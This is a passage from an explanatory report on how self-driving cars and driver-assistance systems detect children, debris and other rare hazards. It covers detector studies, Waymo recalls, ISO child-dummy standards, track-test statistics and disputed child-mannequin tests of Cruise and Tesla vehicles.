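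These scores make the detectors look worse than they are, because finding a child but labelling her an adult counts as a mistake, even though a car should brake for either. Ma and colleagues found that detectors most often confused a rare class with the common one in its group, for example by mistaking children for adults. The label still matters when the car has to predict whether a child will wait at the kerb.

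Small objects such as strollers reflect so few laser pulses that even people struggle to pick them out in lidar data. Ma and colleagues therefore took each object's position from lidar and, when the two sensors disagreed about what it was, its label from a separate camera detector. Camera detectors can learn from much larger collections of ordinary photographs, which contain more examples of rare objects. Combining the two detectors raised the score on rare classes to 29.2. Replacing the camera detector's output with perfect hand-drawn boxes raised it to 73.6, so the lidar had located most of the rare objects and the larger problem was the camera detector's failure to recognise them.

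### Posture, clothing and partly hidden bodies

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined posture instead of age, testing eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The labels mark each person's joints and show which are hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, a hidden hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points for a hidden upper-body joint and 4.7 for a hidden part of the head. A typical case is someone whose legs are hidden behind a parked car, and a short child standing there is more likely than an adult to have little more than her head showing.

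The detectors also had a miss rate for people seen from the side that was 3.0 percentage points higher than for people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. People crossing the road are usually side-on to the car. Pedestrians with straight legs close together, who are often standing still, had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than those with bent or open legs.

These differences remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues left out the smaller figures, so they don't come from size alone. They also don't simply reflect how common each posture is. The detectors missed pedestrians with straight elbows more often than those with bent elbows, even though straight elbows were three times as common. Only adding more pictures of an under-represented group may therefore leave some of the gap.

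The study did not cover crawling or lying down. A detector that relies on the usual upright shape will probably do worse on a crawling baby, who is wider than she is tall, and on a child whose Halloween costume covers the outline of her head and limbs. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems for protecting vulnerable road users, reports that detectors can miss people in wheelchairs because of their low seated height, or confuse them with small vehicles and fixed obstacles. It also notes that systems often mistake people with strollers for ordinary pedestrians. A car that makes this mistake might leave room for the adult but not for the baby in the stroller.

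### Objects that aren't on the list

A conventional detector chooses from a fixed list of classes, such as the ten in the standard nuScenes test. During training, anything without a label counts as background, so a detector trained on images with unlabelled mattresses learns to ignore mattresses. A "debris" class only partly solves the problem, because a shredded tyre, a ladder and a sheet of plywood have little in common that a detector could learn.

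Low confidence doesn't reliably reveal these mistakes, since networks can be over-confident about unfamiliar things. In Scale's *Taking Autonomous Driving from Research to Reality with Drago Anguelov* (2021), Anguelov suggested using networks that estimate their own uncertainty, with a simpler fallback when that uncertainty is high.

General obstacle detection looks for anything that rises above the road, so it doesn't need a list of known objects. It can detect a mattress without identifying it, but it needs enough lidar points or a good enough estimate of depth, and it can mistake a bump in the road for an obstacle. Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates whether each one contains something solid. The size of the cubes limits what it can represent. For example, a box 0.25 m on each side fills only about a quarter of a cube 0.4 m on each side.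 Holes are also hard to represent because they contain nothing solid.

Anomaly detection looks for parts of an image that don't fit what the software has learned about roads. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) describes a system that does this with two existing models and no further training. The first, SAM 2, outlines the road, and the system marks places within the outline where SAM 2 has low confidence that the surface is road. The system then discards tiny specks and the car's own bonnet. It uses depth estimates from the second model to discard patches that are level with the surrounding road, such as manhole covers, painted lines and shadows.

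They tested it on three public image datasets and compared it with seven other methods. The percentages below are the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

| Test set | Images | New method | Best of the seven others |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, small obstacles on German roads | 1,203 | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| RoadObstacle, more varied obstacles and conditions | 412 | 3.8% | 13.1% |
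| RoadAnomaly, unusual objects anywhere in the scene | 100 | 69.7% | 50.4% |

The method did badly on RoadAnomaly because it searches only the road, while many of that set's objects are elsewhere. This is a real limitation for a car, since a toddler at the kerb isn't on the road yet. The seven methods were also fairly simple. On a similar test of small road obstacles, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the best results still came from a method trained on examples of unusual objects. Somebody has to supply those examples, which was the original difficulty.

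Even with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, the method wrongly flags 19,000 pixels if the road fills 500,000 pixels of an image. The box at 50 m covers only about 75. Discarding small patches of flagged pixels removes many of the false alarms, but Varghese and colleagues discard every patch under 200 pixels. With the camera described earlier, their system would discard the box until the car was within about 30 m of it, and a car at 45 mph needs 35 m to stop.

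Researchers also chose the obstacles in these tests. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) describes the LostAndFound obstacles as boxes, stones, tires and plastic objects that people deliberately placed on the road.

### Missed objects and needless braking

A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and engineers choose the lowest score that the car will act on. With a high threshold the car misses more people, and with a low one it brakes for more shadows. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured miss rates at four thresholds, and the results for three of their detectors were:

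| Lowest score accepted | YOLOv12-S, without pedestrian training | F2DNet | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 11.4% | 5.6% |
| 0.50 | 31.3% | 20.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.75 | 62.0% | 39.5% | 10.8% |

Accepting detections with any score looks best here only because the table doesn't include false alarms. Cascade R-CNN's results worsen much less than the other detectors' as the threshold rises, so a better detector makes choosing a threshold easier but still doesn't remove the need to choose one.

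Rare hazards make the trade-off worse. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles, a car meets debris it must stop for. Its detector finds 95% of this debris but raises a false alarm every 100 miles. Over 10,000 miles, the car will make about one necessary emergency stop and 100 needless ones. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would make 40,000 needless stops a week, each with a risk of being hit from behind.

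In theory, engineers could set the threshold by comparing the harms. If p is the probability that the object is real, M is the harm of hitting it and F is the harm of a needless stop, the car should brake when

p > F/(F + M)

If hitting a child is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability that an object ahead is a child exceeds about 0.01%. But a detector's confidence score isn't a probability. To check that about one in 10,000 objects scored at 0.01% is a child, engineers would need tens of thousands of correctly labeled objects with that score, which they don't have for rare hazards.

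The car can also wait for more evidence, but at 25 mph and ten images a second, it travels 3.4 m while waiting for three more images. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe was an extreme version of this. It is often better to slow down gently while the detection is still uncertain. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph reduces the stopping distance from 13.4 m to about 6 m, and if the object turns out to be a shadow, the passengers have lost a second or two.

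### Waymo's recalls over a pole, gates and chains

In June 2024, Waymo recalled its software after an empty car drove into a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Sensors can pick up a pole without much difficulty, even though it is thin. A pole 0.3 m wide spans about 10 pixels across at 50 m and is tall enough to cross dozens of lidar lines. The car had detected the pole, but according to Waymo, the software gave it a low damage score, meaning that it underestimated how much harm a collision would do.

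Chains are much harder to see. A chain 1 cm thick spans about 0.01° at 50 m, which is a third of a pixel and a tenth of the gap between lidar lines. Even at 10 m, a level chain could hang between two lines. A gate is bigger, but lidar pulses and light from the road behind pass through the gaps between its bars. Gates also open and close, so a map can't show whether the way is clear.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), NHTSA knew of seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was injured. The recall covered 1,212 cars, all of which had received corrected software by 26 December 2024, more than four months before Waymo decided on the recall. NHTSA's summary of the defect mentions only that the software may cause cars to hit such barriers. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system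 detected or responded to the object. That covers nearly every kind of failure, so an outside engineer can't tell whether the cars failed to detect the chains or detected them and drove on.

Waymo wrote that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but it gave no rate before or after. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December 2024, five weeks into the update's rollout across the fleet, and the report doesn't specify which version that car was running.

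Two later recalls also involve what the car does after detection. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed but might not stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) describes cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

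## How a hazard is rebuilt on a test track

A recall report rarely has enough detail to show which step of the driving task went wrong. On a closed track, engineers can stage the same hazard many times, change one thing at a time, and record what the car detected and when it braked. They use replicas, which are copies of the hazard made with dummies, props or hired actors. The results are useful only if the car responds to the replica much as it would to the real hazard.

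### What a replica has to copy

A track test is repeatable if the same team, using the same car and equipment, can create nearly the same scene on every run. It is reproducible if another team can create that scene on another track from a written description. Fidelity is how closely the replica matches the real hazard in the ways that affect the car's response. A test can have one of these qualities without the others. A cardboard cut-out of a child on a rail would make a test highly repeatable, but its fidelity would be poor for lidar, which would measure a flat board, and for radar, which would barely detect it.

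Repeatability depends mainly on motion and timing, because a small timing error can turn a pass into a collision. A car at 25 mph needs 13.4 m to stop, assuming the usual half-second delay. If a dummy appears that far ahead, the car stops just short of it. If the dummy appears a tenth of a second late, the car is 1.1 m closer and hits it at about 9 mph.

The car's own timing varies too. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) answers carmakers' objections to a US rule on emergency braking. One was that, in research on three cars, the time left before impact when braking began varied by at least 0.15 s. At 25 mph, that is 1.7 m of road.

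Reproducible tests depend on written specifications. Standard 19206-2 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) covers pedestrian surrogate targets, which are soft dummies that a car can safely hit and that look like people to cameras, radar and lidar. Engineers measure the radar echo of real people, set upper and lower limits, and check that the dummy's echo falls between them. The standard recommends a black T-shirt and blue jeans, loose enough to look natural but not so loose that they flutter. The fabric's infrared reflectivity also matters because lidar depends on it.

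Motion affects how closely a dummy resembles a person, as well as how repeatable the test is. A walking person's legs swing faster and slower than her body moves, so her radar echo contains a spread of speeds, known as the micro-Doppler effect. The ISO standard allows dummies with fixed legs, but if the legs move, the spread has to be comparable to a real pedestrian's. A car that relies on leg movement to recognise people might miss a dummy with rigid legs, which would be little evidence that it would miss a child. The standard also makes body heat optional, and the dummies in common use in 2018 didn't have it, so a dummy may be harder than a child for a car with a thermal camera to detect.

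Hired actors avoid these problems, but they never move in quite the same way twice, and testers can't let a car come close to hitting them. Debris is easier, since testers can use real boxes and ladders, but a falling box tumbles differently each time, so the test is hard to repeat.

The surroundings on a test track strongly affect an automated driving system, which may slow down for a parked car, a sign or a junction on its map. Even a stop sign left over from another test can change the result. Emergency braking is hardly affected because it responds mostly to the object ahead.

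### Running one test

To recreate the case of the toddler who steps out from between two parked cars, the testers first check that the situation lies within the car's operational design domain. They then describe it in numbers: where the parked cars stand, where the child starts, how fast she moves, how fast the car approaches and how much light there is. Anything they leave out may vary between runs without their noticing.

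Next, testers attach a dummy to a self-propelled platform or a system of cables that can move it. ISO recommends that hitting the dummy at 60 km/h (37 mph) cause no more than cosmetic damage to the car, and that testers be able to repair the dummy on the spot with hand tools. Radar might detect a metal platform more easily than a small body, so the platform could reveal the presence of a child dummy. The guidance on radar echoes therefore applies to the dummy and its platform together.

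The testers then have to decide when the dummy should start moving. If the car travels at speed v, and the dummy travels a distance s at speed u to reach the point where their paths cross, the dummy should start when the car is this far from that point:

x = v·s/u

A dummy moving at 5 km/h (1.39 m/s) takes 2.9 s to cover 4 m. A car at 25 mph covers 32 m in that time, so the equipment should release the dummy when the car is 32 m away. Testers also have to allow for the time the dummy takes to reach that speed.

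This calculation works when the car holds a set speed, as it does in tests of emergency braking. An automated driving system chooses its own speed. If the car in the example slows to 15 mph just as the dummy starts, it will still be 13 m away when the dummy reaches the middle of the lane. It needs only about 6 m to stop from that speed, so the test becomes easy. Graubohm and colleagues note that testers would have to synchronise the dummy with the car's actual speed. The most direct way is to let the car's planning software trigger the dummy, but outside testers can't do that without the developer's help.

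The crew then repeats the run, resetting the child dummy each time. Once they have enough runs of one version, they change a single factor, such as the dummy's speed, its clothing or the gap between the parked cars. If they change two factors at once and the car fails, they won't know which one caused the failure.

The simplest pass criterion is that the car doesn't touch the dummy. NHTSA uses it in its emergency-braking rule and refused a request to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. A car could pass by braking for everything, so the rule also includes two tests for needless braking.

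Engineers record whether the car hits the dummy. To work out why a car failed, they also record when it first detected the dummy, what label it assigned, what path it predicted and when it commanded the brakes.

### Official child dummies and tests

ISO 19206-2 describes one child dummy, which represents a six- or seven-year-old in a running pose, leaning about 12° from upright. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for buyers, uses it in a test with parked cars. The car under test drives past a large parked vehicle, and the dummy comes out from behind it at 5 km/h. Testers time the dummy so that the middle of the car's front would hit it if the car didn't brake. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, has a very similar test.

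The dummy is in a running pose but moves at 5 km/h, a walking pace, so a car that passes the test might still hit a child who dashes out. The test also gives no credit for slowing down before the child appears, which may matter most when parked cars hide her.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets separate rules for fully automated vehicles. When Graubohm and colleagues examined it in 2023, it required track tests with pedestrians moving at 5 km/h, but none in which a child emerged from behind an obstruction. It did require the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who crossed from a hidden position. Graubohm and colleagues considered this physically impossible in some situations, and a simple calculation supports them. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 11 m to slow from 40 to 20 km/h. If the pedestrian appears less than 5.6 m ahead, the car reaches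 her before it starts braking.

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 will require new cars and light trucks to have emergency braking that responds to pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph). In one of its track tests, a pedestrian mannequin crosses the road from behind an obstruction. NHTSA corrected this test in 2024 because it was harder than intended for very narrow cars when run at the edge of the permitted tolerances. Tests that followed the original instructions could therefore differ in difficulty from car to car.

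Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small manufacturers have another year. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move both dates back by two years. The public can still comment, and the current deadlines apply until NHTSA adopts a change, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final. A carmakers' association has also sued over the rule. A court put the lawsuit on hold in February 2025, and it was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

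The proposal retreats from NHTSA's 2024 position that carmakers could meet the standard by 2029. At the time, NHTSA noted that the share of cars avoiding a stationary vehicle on every run of a 70 km/h test had risen from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year. But in its 2026 announcement, NHTSA reported that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

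The rule covers only emergency braking. According to a US regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, the country has no uniform way to assess automated driving systems. NHTSA plans to develop tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", with a first request for comments scheduled for October 2026. Those criteria don't include how closely a replica matches the real hazard, although a repeatable test with a poor replica would produce the same misleading result each time.

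None of these tests involves a child younger than about six. Dummies for younger children had no common specification until August 2025, when ISO published standard 19206-9 (ISO, 2025). It covers dummies representing an infant of 9 to 12 months and a two-year-old.

| Dummy | Required posture | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Infant | Standing | 73 cm |
| Infant | Sitting | 47 cm |
| Infant | Crawling | 34 cm |
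| Toddler | Standing or walking | 85 cm |
| Toddler | Sitting | 54 cm |

There is now a standard crawling infant dummy, but neither ISO document lists a child lying down. The crawling dummy is a poor substitute because it is at least twice as high as a toddler lying on her back, whose head would measure 17 cm from front to back and torso 11.5 cm, according to the standard. The toddler dummy has movable joints, so testers could lay it on the road, but they would have no agreed measurements of what radar and lidar should detect. If two laboratories got different results, they might not know whether the cars or the dummies were responsible.

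The small dummies are also mainly for parking tests. ISO intends them for cars moving at up to 30 km/h (19 mph), mostly as stationary targets, and allows their lidar and radar signatures to be realistic only within 10 m. A car at 30 km/h can stop within that range, in about 8.5 m. But a robotaxi at 25 mph has to react at least 13.4 m away, where a dummy that meets the standard may not have a child's lidar or radar signature. For radar, the standard recommends measuring older children and scaling the results down, so the toddler's signature is partly an estimate even at close range.

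### Porta-potties and spilled boxes

Companies can stage hazards that no official test includes. Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) describes a team whose job was to invent "rare and diabolical" situations. In one test, people came out of a roadside portable toilet, either slowly or in a leap. The team also varied the car's position, distance and speed. When the car did something unexpected, engineers looked for the cause and adjusted the software.

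They then recreated the scene in simulation and varied it further, for example by making the pedestrian taller or having him run into traffic at a different angle. They could turn one track scene into hundreds or thousands of simulated versions.

Waymo does much of this staging at Castle, a former air force base in Merced County, California. When Consumer Reports visited, the company had been testing cars for about eight years and had a library of more than 20,000 staged situations. Four employees played a careless moving crew and spilled boxes from a truck in front of a Waymo car while another car approached from the opposite direction. The Waymo car stopped, let the other car pass, and then drove around the boxes. The crew repeated the scene twice, slightly changing when the boxes fell.

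By 2020, the library had grown to more than 40,000 situations, not counting variations, and the site covered 113 acres. Waymo drew the situations from national crash databases, its test drivers' experiences on the road, staff suggestions and the needs of engineers working on new functions. Some had never happened to its cars, and others happened once in hundreds of millions of miles. In one test, a pile of garbage fell off a truck ahead of the car. Engineers also check the track and the simulator against each other by staging situations that the car has already handled in simulation. If the car behaves differently on the track, the simulator may need correcting.

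This is a sensible way to look for hazards missing from fleet data, and staging them costs far less than waiting for them. But the 40,000 figure counts the situations people thought to stage and doesn't measure how often the cars failed. Waymo has also been reluctant to give details that would let outsiders judge the tests. When Consumer Reports asked how many times the team would repeat the box test, the head of the programme wouldn't say.

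### The car that saw the dummy too early

Waymo gave a fuller account of its track testing in 2023, in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*. Schnelle, Kusano and three colleagues, all employed by Waymo, put a driverless Waymo system through existing tests for emergency braking and driver assistance. They chose tests they expected to be difficult, including Euro NCAP's child behind parked cars, three tests with a cyclist and several with other vehicles. They first tried to follow the official procedure for each test.

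The child test didn't go as planned. The dummy needs room to get up to speed, so it starts well to the side of the two parked vehicles, and the car's sensors detected it there before it went out of view. The software kept track of the dummy and slowed the car before the dummy emerged, so the test didn't produce an emergency.

The car also slowed sometimes because it couldn't tell whether the vehicles beside it were parked or had only stopped in a lane, and at some places on the track it slowed for an intersection ahead. The official procedure specifies the road surface and lane markings in detail, but it doesn't cover these situations because it was written for systems that don't use detailed maps.

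The testers therefore changed the scene in four ways:

- They placed two more vehicles beside the original pair, to hide the dummy's starting position.
- They put objects under the vehicles, so that the sensors couldn't detect the child through the gap beneath them.
- They deleted a side road and a stop sign from the car's map.
- They covered every sign on the track.

With these changes, the car kept up the required speed and the dummy came out unexpectedly. The car never touched the dummy in tests at 10, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph).

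The other tests needed similar changes. The Waymo car detected a hidden cyclist over, between and under the parked vehicles, so the testers added a taller vehicle and blocked the gaps underneath. In another test, the vehicle ahead changes lanes to reveal a stopped car. The Waymo car detected the stopped car over the top of that vehicle, so the testers used a taller one. They made a third test harder by having a dummy car cut in 3 m ahead instead of 7.5 m. They couldn't make the dummy brake harder than 0.5 g, because its platform couldn't do so repeatably without damaging its wheels. The Waymo car avoided contact in every run of every test, with and without the changes.

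Schnelle and colleagues conclude that the existing protocols don't suit a system like theirs. Tests of last-second braking are designed for a car that does nothing until the last second, but their car avoided situations that required last-second braking. They warn that passing the unmodified tests could create false confidence, since the car might never have faced the intended danger. They also doubt that track tests could ever compare robotaxis fairly, because each system responds to different features of the road and a software update can make old results obsolete. They recommend relying on simulation and road driving instead.

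A sceptic would say that Waymo altered its own test. The company chose the tests, edited the map, ran the car, decided when the scene was right and reported the results. It then concluded that outside organisations shouldn't rely on such tests and should look to methods that Waymo largely runs itself in practice. The published results list a pass at each speed, but not the number of runs or how much room the car had left. Nobody else could reproduce the tests from the paper, and an outside laboratory couldn't have edited the map without Waymo's cooperation.

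Both readings are partly right. The changes almost certainly made the tests harder, because each one either removed a reason for the car to slow down or hid the dummy for longer. They therefore don't look like an attempt to make the tests easier to pass. The modified scene is also a better replica of a crash like the one in Santa Monica, where, by Waymo's account, the car couldn't detect the girl until she stepped out.

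But the changes also removed the car's choice of speed from the test, and regulators are investigating that choice in the Santa Monica case. Testers could run the scene twice. In the first version, they would leave the car free to slow down, and would record its speed when the child appears. In the second, they would hide the child completely, hold the car to a set speed, and record how well it brakes. A car that does well only in the first version depends on slowing down in advance, and may hit a child who appears without warning.

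Map editing is more worrying as a precedent. Deleting an intersection from the map made this test harder, but a developer could just as easily make a test easier by adding a feature that slows its car to a crawl past the parked vehicles. Schnelle and colleagues warn that special maps create a risk of tampering, and that even a map made in good faith may make a test unfair. Independent testers could reduce the risk by using a straight stretch of track with no junctions or signs and checking the map themselves.

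### How many runs are enough

The method that limits how often a fleet could be meeting a hazard it has never recorded also works for track runs. If a car gets through n independent runs without a collision, the 95% upper bound on f, the fraction of runs in which it would hit the dummy, is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs, f is 0.139, so a car that hits the child about one time in seven would still have a 5% chance of completing all 20 runs without a collision.

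| Runs without a collision | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

The reporters at Castle saw the car handle the spilled boxes three times. Even if all three runs had been identical, three successes would rule out only failure rates above 63%. Waymo presumably did many more runs in private, but nobody outside the company can quantify the result.

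The pass rule matters as much as the number of runs. Carmakers asked NHTSA to let a car pass if, for example, it avoided contact in five runs out of seven. A car that hits the dummy 14% of the time would pass that test about 94% of the time. If it had to avoid contact in all seven runs, it would pass only 35% of the time. NHTSA refused, and its rule allows no failed runs. The carmakers had a point about consistency. In NHTSA's tests with a vehicle ahead, only one 2023 model avoided contact in every scenario at every speed, and even that car didn't avoid contact on every run of the hardest test.

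Collisions are more informative than clean runs. One collision proves that the car can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often. With one collision in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 22%. With five, it is plausibly between 10% and 46%, and the engineers have a reproducible failure, meaning a wrong response that recurs at a measurable rate when they stage the same situation. They can study its cause and later check whether a repair has lowered the rate.

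These calculations apply only if the testers fix the number of runs in advance and don't change the software between runs. If they restart the count after each collision, even a poor car will eventually manage 20 clean runs in a row. Waymo's engineers adjust the software at Castle until the car passes. That's a good way to improve a car, but only the runs after the last adjustment are evidence of how well it works.

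Twenty runs of the same scene may also be fewer than 20 independent trials. With the same dummy, clothes and sunlight each time, the software receives nearly the same data and tends to make the same decision. The 14% bound then applies only to that scene, and the software may respond differently to a child in another coat.

*Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2019), a proposal from the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, addresses part of this problem by choosing the speeds and distances in a test at random within set limits. If these values are public and never change, developers can tune their cars to them, and a pass reveals little about how the cars handle other values. To keep the test fair, every car would get the same number of easy and hard cases. Random choice also means that if 20 randomly chosen versions produce no collision, the 14% bound covers the average failure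 rate over the whole range, including versions that nobody staged.

A car with a low average failure rate can still fail often under a particular combination of conditions. Suppose testers want to show that the car fails less than 5% of the time in every version of the parked-car scene, and they consider five values each for the child's height, her speed, her clothing, the lighting and the gap between the vehicles. That makes 3,125 versions, and at 59 runs each, they would need more than 184,000 runs without a collision. No track crew could do that for one hazard, let alone 40,000, so companies stage a few versions with physical dummies and simulate most of the others.

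## What track tests with child dummies have shown

Companies seldom publish the failures they find on their own tracks. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents, campaigners, consumer organisations and a university laboratory. In some tests the car hit a child dummy on every run, and in others it stopped every time. The tests used different software, speeds and scenes, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

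### The dummy that Cruise's car had detected

In November 2023, the news site The Intercept reported on internal safety documents from Cruise. In one test, a Cruise car detected a toddler-sized dummy and the car's body missed it, but the side mirror hit it at 28 mph.

According to The Intercept, Cruise had no reliable classifier for small children, so its cars couldn't consistently take extra care around them. Staff also noted "low exposure to small VRUs" (vulnerable road users), which left them little data on how the cars behaved near children. They worried that the cars might drive too fast at crosswalks, according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* (2023). In one simulation-based assessment, staff wrote that they couldn't rule out that a driverless car would have hit a child.

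The cars also struggled to detect large holes. Cruise ran fewer cars in the daytime, when more children are out. That would reduce the number of children its cars met, but not the chance of hitting one they did meet.

Cruise disputed the report. Erik Moser, a spokesman, said that its cars had always detected children, and that a car avoids an obstruction before identifying it. He added that Cruise had already fixed each problem, that none had come from experience on the road, and that the car in the mirror test was going faster than Cruise's cars could on any public road.

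This car had detected the dummy and still hit it. It isn't clear whether the software failed to recognise the dummy as a child, or recognised it and still planned to pass too close. Moser is right that a car can avoid a child without labelling her, but because a toddler may step towards the car, a car that can't tell toddlers from posts has to leave as much room around every post as it would around a toddler.

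His point about speed is stronger, since a failure outside the operational design domain is weak evidence about driving inside it. But at a lower speed the mirror would still have hit the dummy, though less hard, unless the software also left more room when driving slower. Results from the same scene at a permitted speed would have settled the question, but Cruise said it couldn't share data from its tests.

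Cruise also told The Intercept that it estimated its fleet might collide with a child once every 300 million miles. A few weeks earlier, it had told Fortune (2023) that its safety record covered over 5 million miles. At the estimated rate, a fleet has a 98% chance of driving 5 million miles without hitting a child. If the true rate were ten times as high, the chance would still be 85%. By the 3/m rule, driving that distance without hitting a child rules out only rates above one collision per 1.7 million miles, which is 180 times Cruise's estimate.

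The estimate must therefore have come mostly from modelling. A natural method is to multiply how often the cars meet a child in danger by how often they would fail to avoid the child. Cruise had weak evidence for both numbers. It had recorded few encounters with children, and its count was unreliable because the cars couldn't reliably recognise small children.

Waymo's record is a rough check on Cruise's figure. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had made contact with children twice in fewer than 220 million miles. If their true rate were one contact per 300 million miles, the chance of at least two in 220 million miles would still be about 17%, so Cruise's figure isn't absurd. But it would mean that Cruise's cars were safer around children than Waymo's appear to be, and Cruise had driven less than 2% of the 300 million miles in its estimate.

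According to Michigan Public (2023), Cruise had already grounded its fleet of nearly 1,000 cars when the documents came out, after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), NHTSA asked Cruise for more information about how its cars behaved near pedestrians. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

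### Child mannequins in front of Teslas

The best-known public tests involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system despite its name. Tesla now calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and warns that it needs a fully attentive driver, according to Engadget's *Tesla blows past stopped school bus and hits kid-sized dummies*.

Most of these tests come from the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns to have FSD banned. *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* (Stumpf, 2022) reports that the group paid for its own 2022 test. The group's backer, Dan O'Dowd, is the chief executive of Green Hills Software, which sells software for automated cars and competes with Tesla in that field.

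In one test, a professional driver took a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta 10.12.2 down a 120-yard lane of cones on a California racetrack. A child-sized mannequin stood at the far end, in plain view. The written procedure was to reach 40 mph, switch on FSD at the start of the lane, and then not touch the wheel or pedals. The Dawn Project reported that the car hit the mannequin in all three runs, at 24 to 27 mph.

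The main dispute was over whether FSD was on. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving smear campaign releases ‘test’* (2022) pointed out that in the published video, the path line on the car's screen stayed grey and the icon for the active system was missing. Electrek suggested that FSD would not start because it relied on map data and the car was on a racetrack, and that the car had simply lost speed on its way to the mannequin. The driver said in an affidavit that he believed FSD was active.

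The Dawn Project then released more footage, and Electrek accepted that FSD was active in it. But in one of those runs, the system alerted the driver to take the wheel well before impact, and the car hit the mannequin at under 20 mph, a speed that didn't match any of the published ones. Electrek accused the group of manipulating its results.

The car didn't make an emergency stop. Slowing from 40 to 25 mph over 100 yards takes an average deceleration of only about 1.1 m/s². With the usual delay and braking rate, it could have stopped from 40 mph in 29 m, less than a third of the distance it had. If FSD was off in some runs, those runs can't be used to judge FSD, but they would still leave open why the car's automatic emergency braking didn't prevent the collision.

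Tesla demanded a public retraction within 24 hours. In Tesla's *Cease and Desist* (2022), a company lawyer called the testing "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent" and wrote that FSD recognises children. She also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which the 2022 Model 3 and Model Y avoided child dummies, but those tests covered emergency braking rather than FSD, the subject of the complaint. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the footage a "scam video". Some Tesla owners ran their own tests with mannequins, and Stumpf reports that some cars avoided the mannequins and others hit them.

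The Dawn Project ran further tests in October 2022 on a public road in Goleta, California, with FSD Beta 10.69.2.2. The driver showed the screen to the camera on each run, which dealt with the earlier objection. The tests took place in daylight and at dusk, with the mannequin moving across the road on a line instead of standing still, and the group reported repeated hits. According to autoevolution, a car hit a stroller at up to 30 mph in another of the group's tests with the same version.

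In a later Dawn Project video, shown in the Los Angeles Times' *Watch this giant teddy bear ‘drive’ a Tesla* (2023), a Tesla on FSD with a giant teddy bear in the driver's seat hits a child mannequin on a private road. The system meant to check for an attentive human gives no warning. The missing warning matters because a defender of driver assistance would say that a human should have braked in all these tests.

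### The school bus in Austin

On 12 June 2025, ten days before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, the Dawn Project and two protest groups staged a test on a street there. They rented a school bus and borrowed a new Model Y through Tesla's 48-hour test-drive offer, according to The Austin Chronicle. The bus stood in the opposite lane with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. As the Tesla passed, a child-sized mannequin came into its path.

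The Dawn Project (2025) reported that the car, running FSD 13.2.9, passed the bus illegally and hit the mannequin in all eight runs. Journalists who covered the event disagreed about several details:

| Detail | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Runs | Eight, according to The Austin Chronicle; six, according to NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* |
| Speed | Accelerating to 25 mph, according to Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla’s First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?* (2025); about 20 mph, according to Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* |
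| Braking | None before the stop sign, according to NewsNation and The Austin Chronicle; a full stop, but too late to miss the mannequin, according to Dnistran |

The accounts of the car's braking may describe different moments. The Austin Chronicle's reporter saw the car pause for a few seconds after each collision, then continue on its route and run over the mannequin again.

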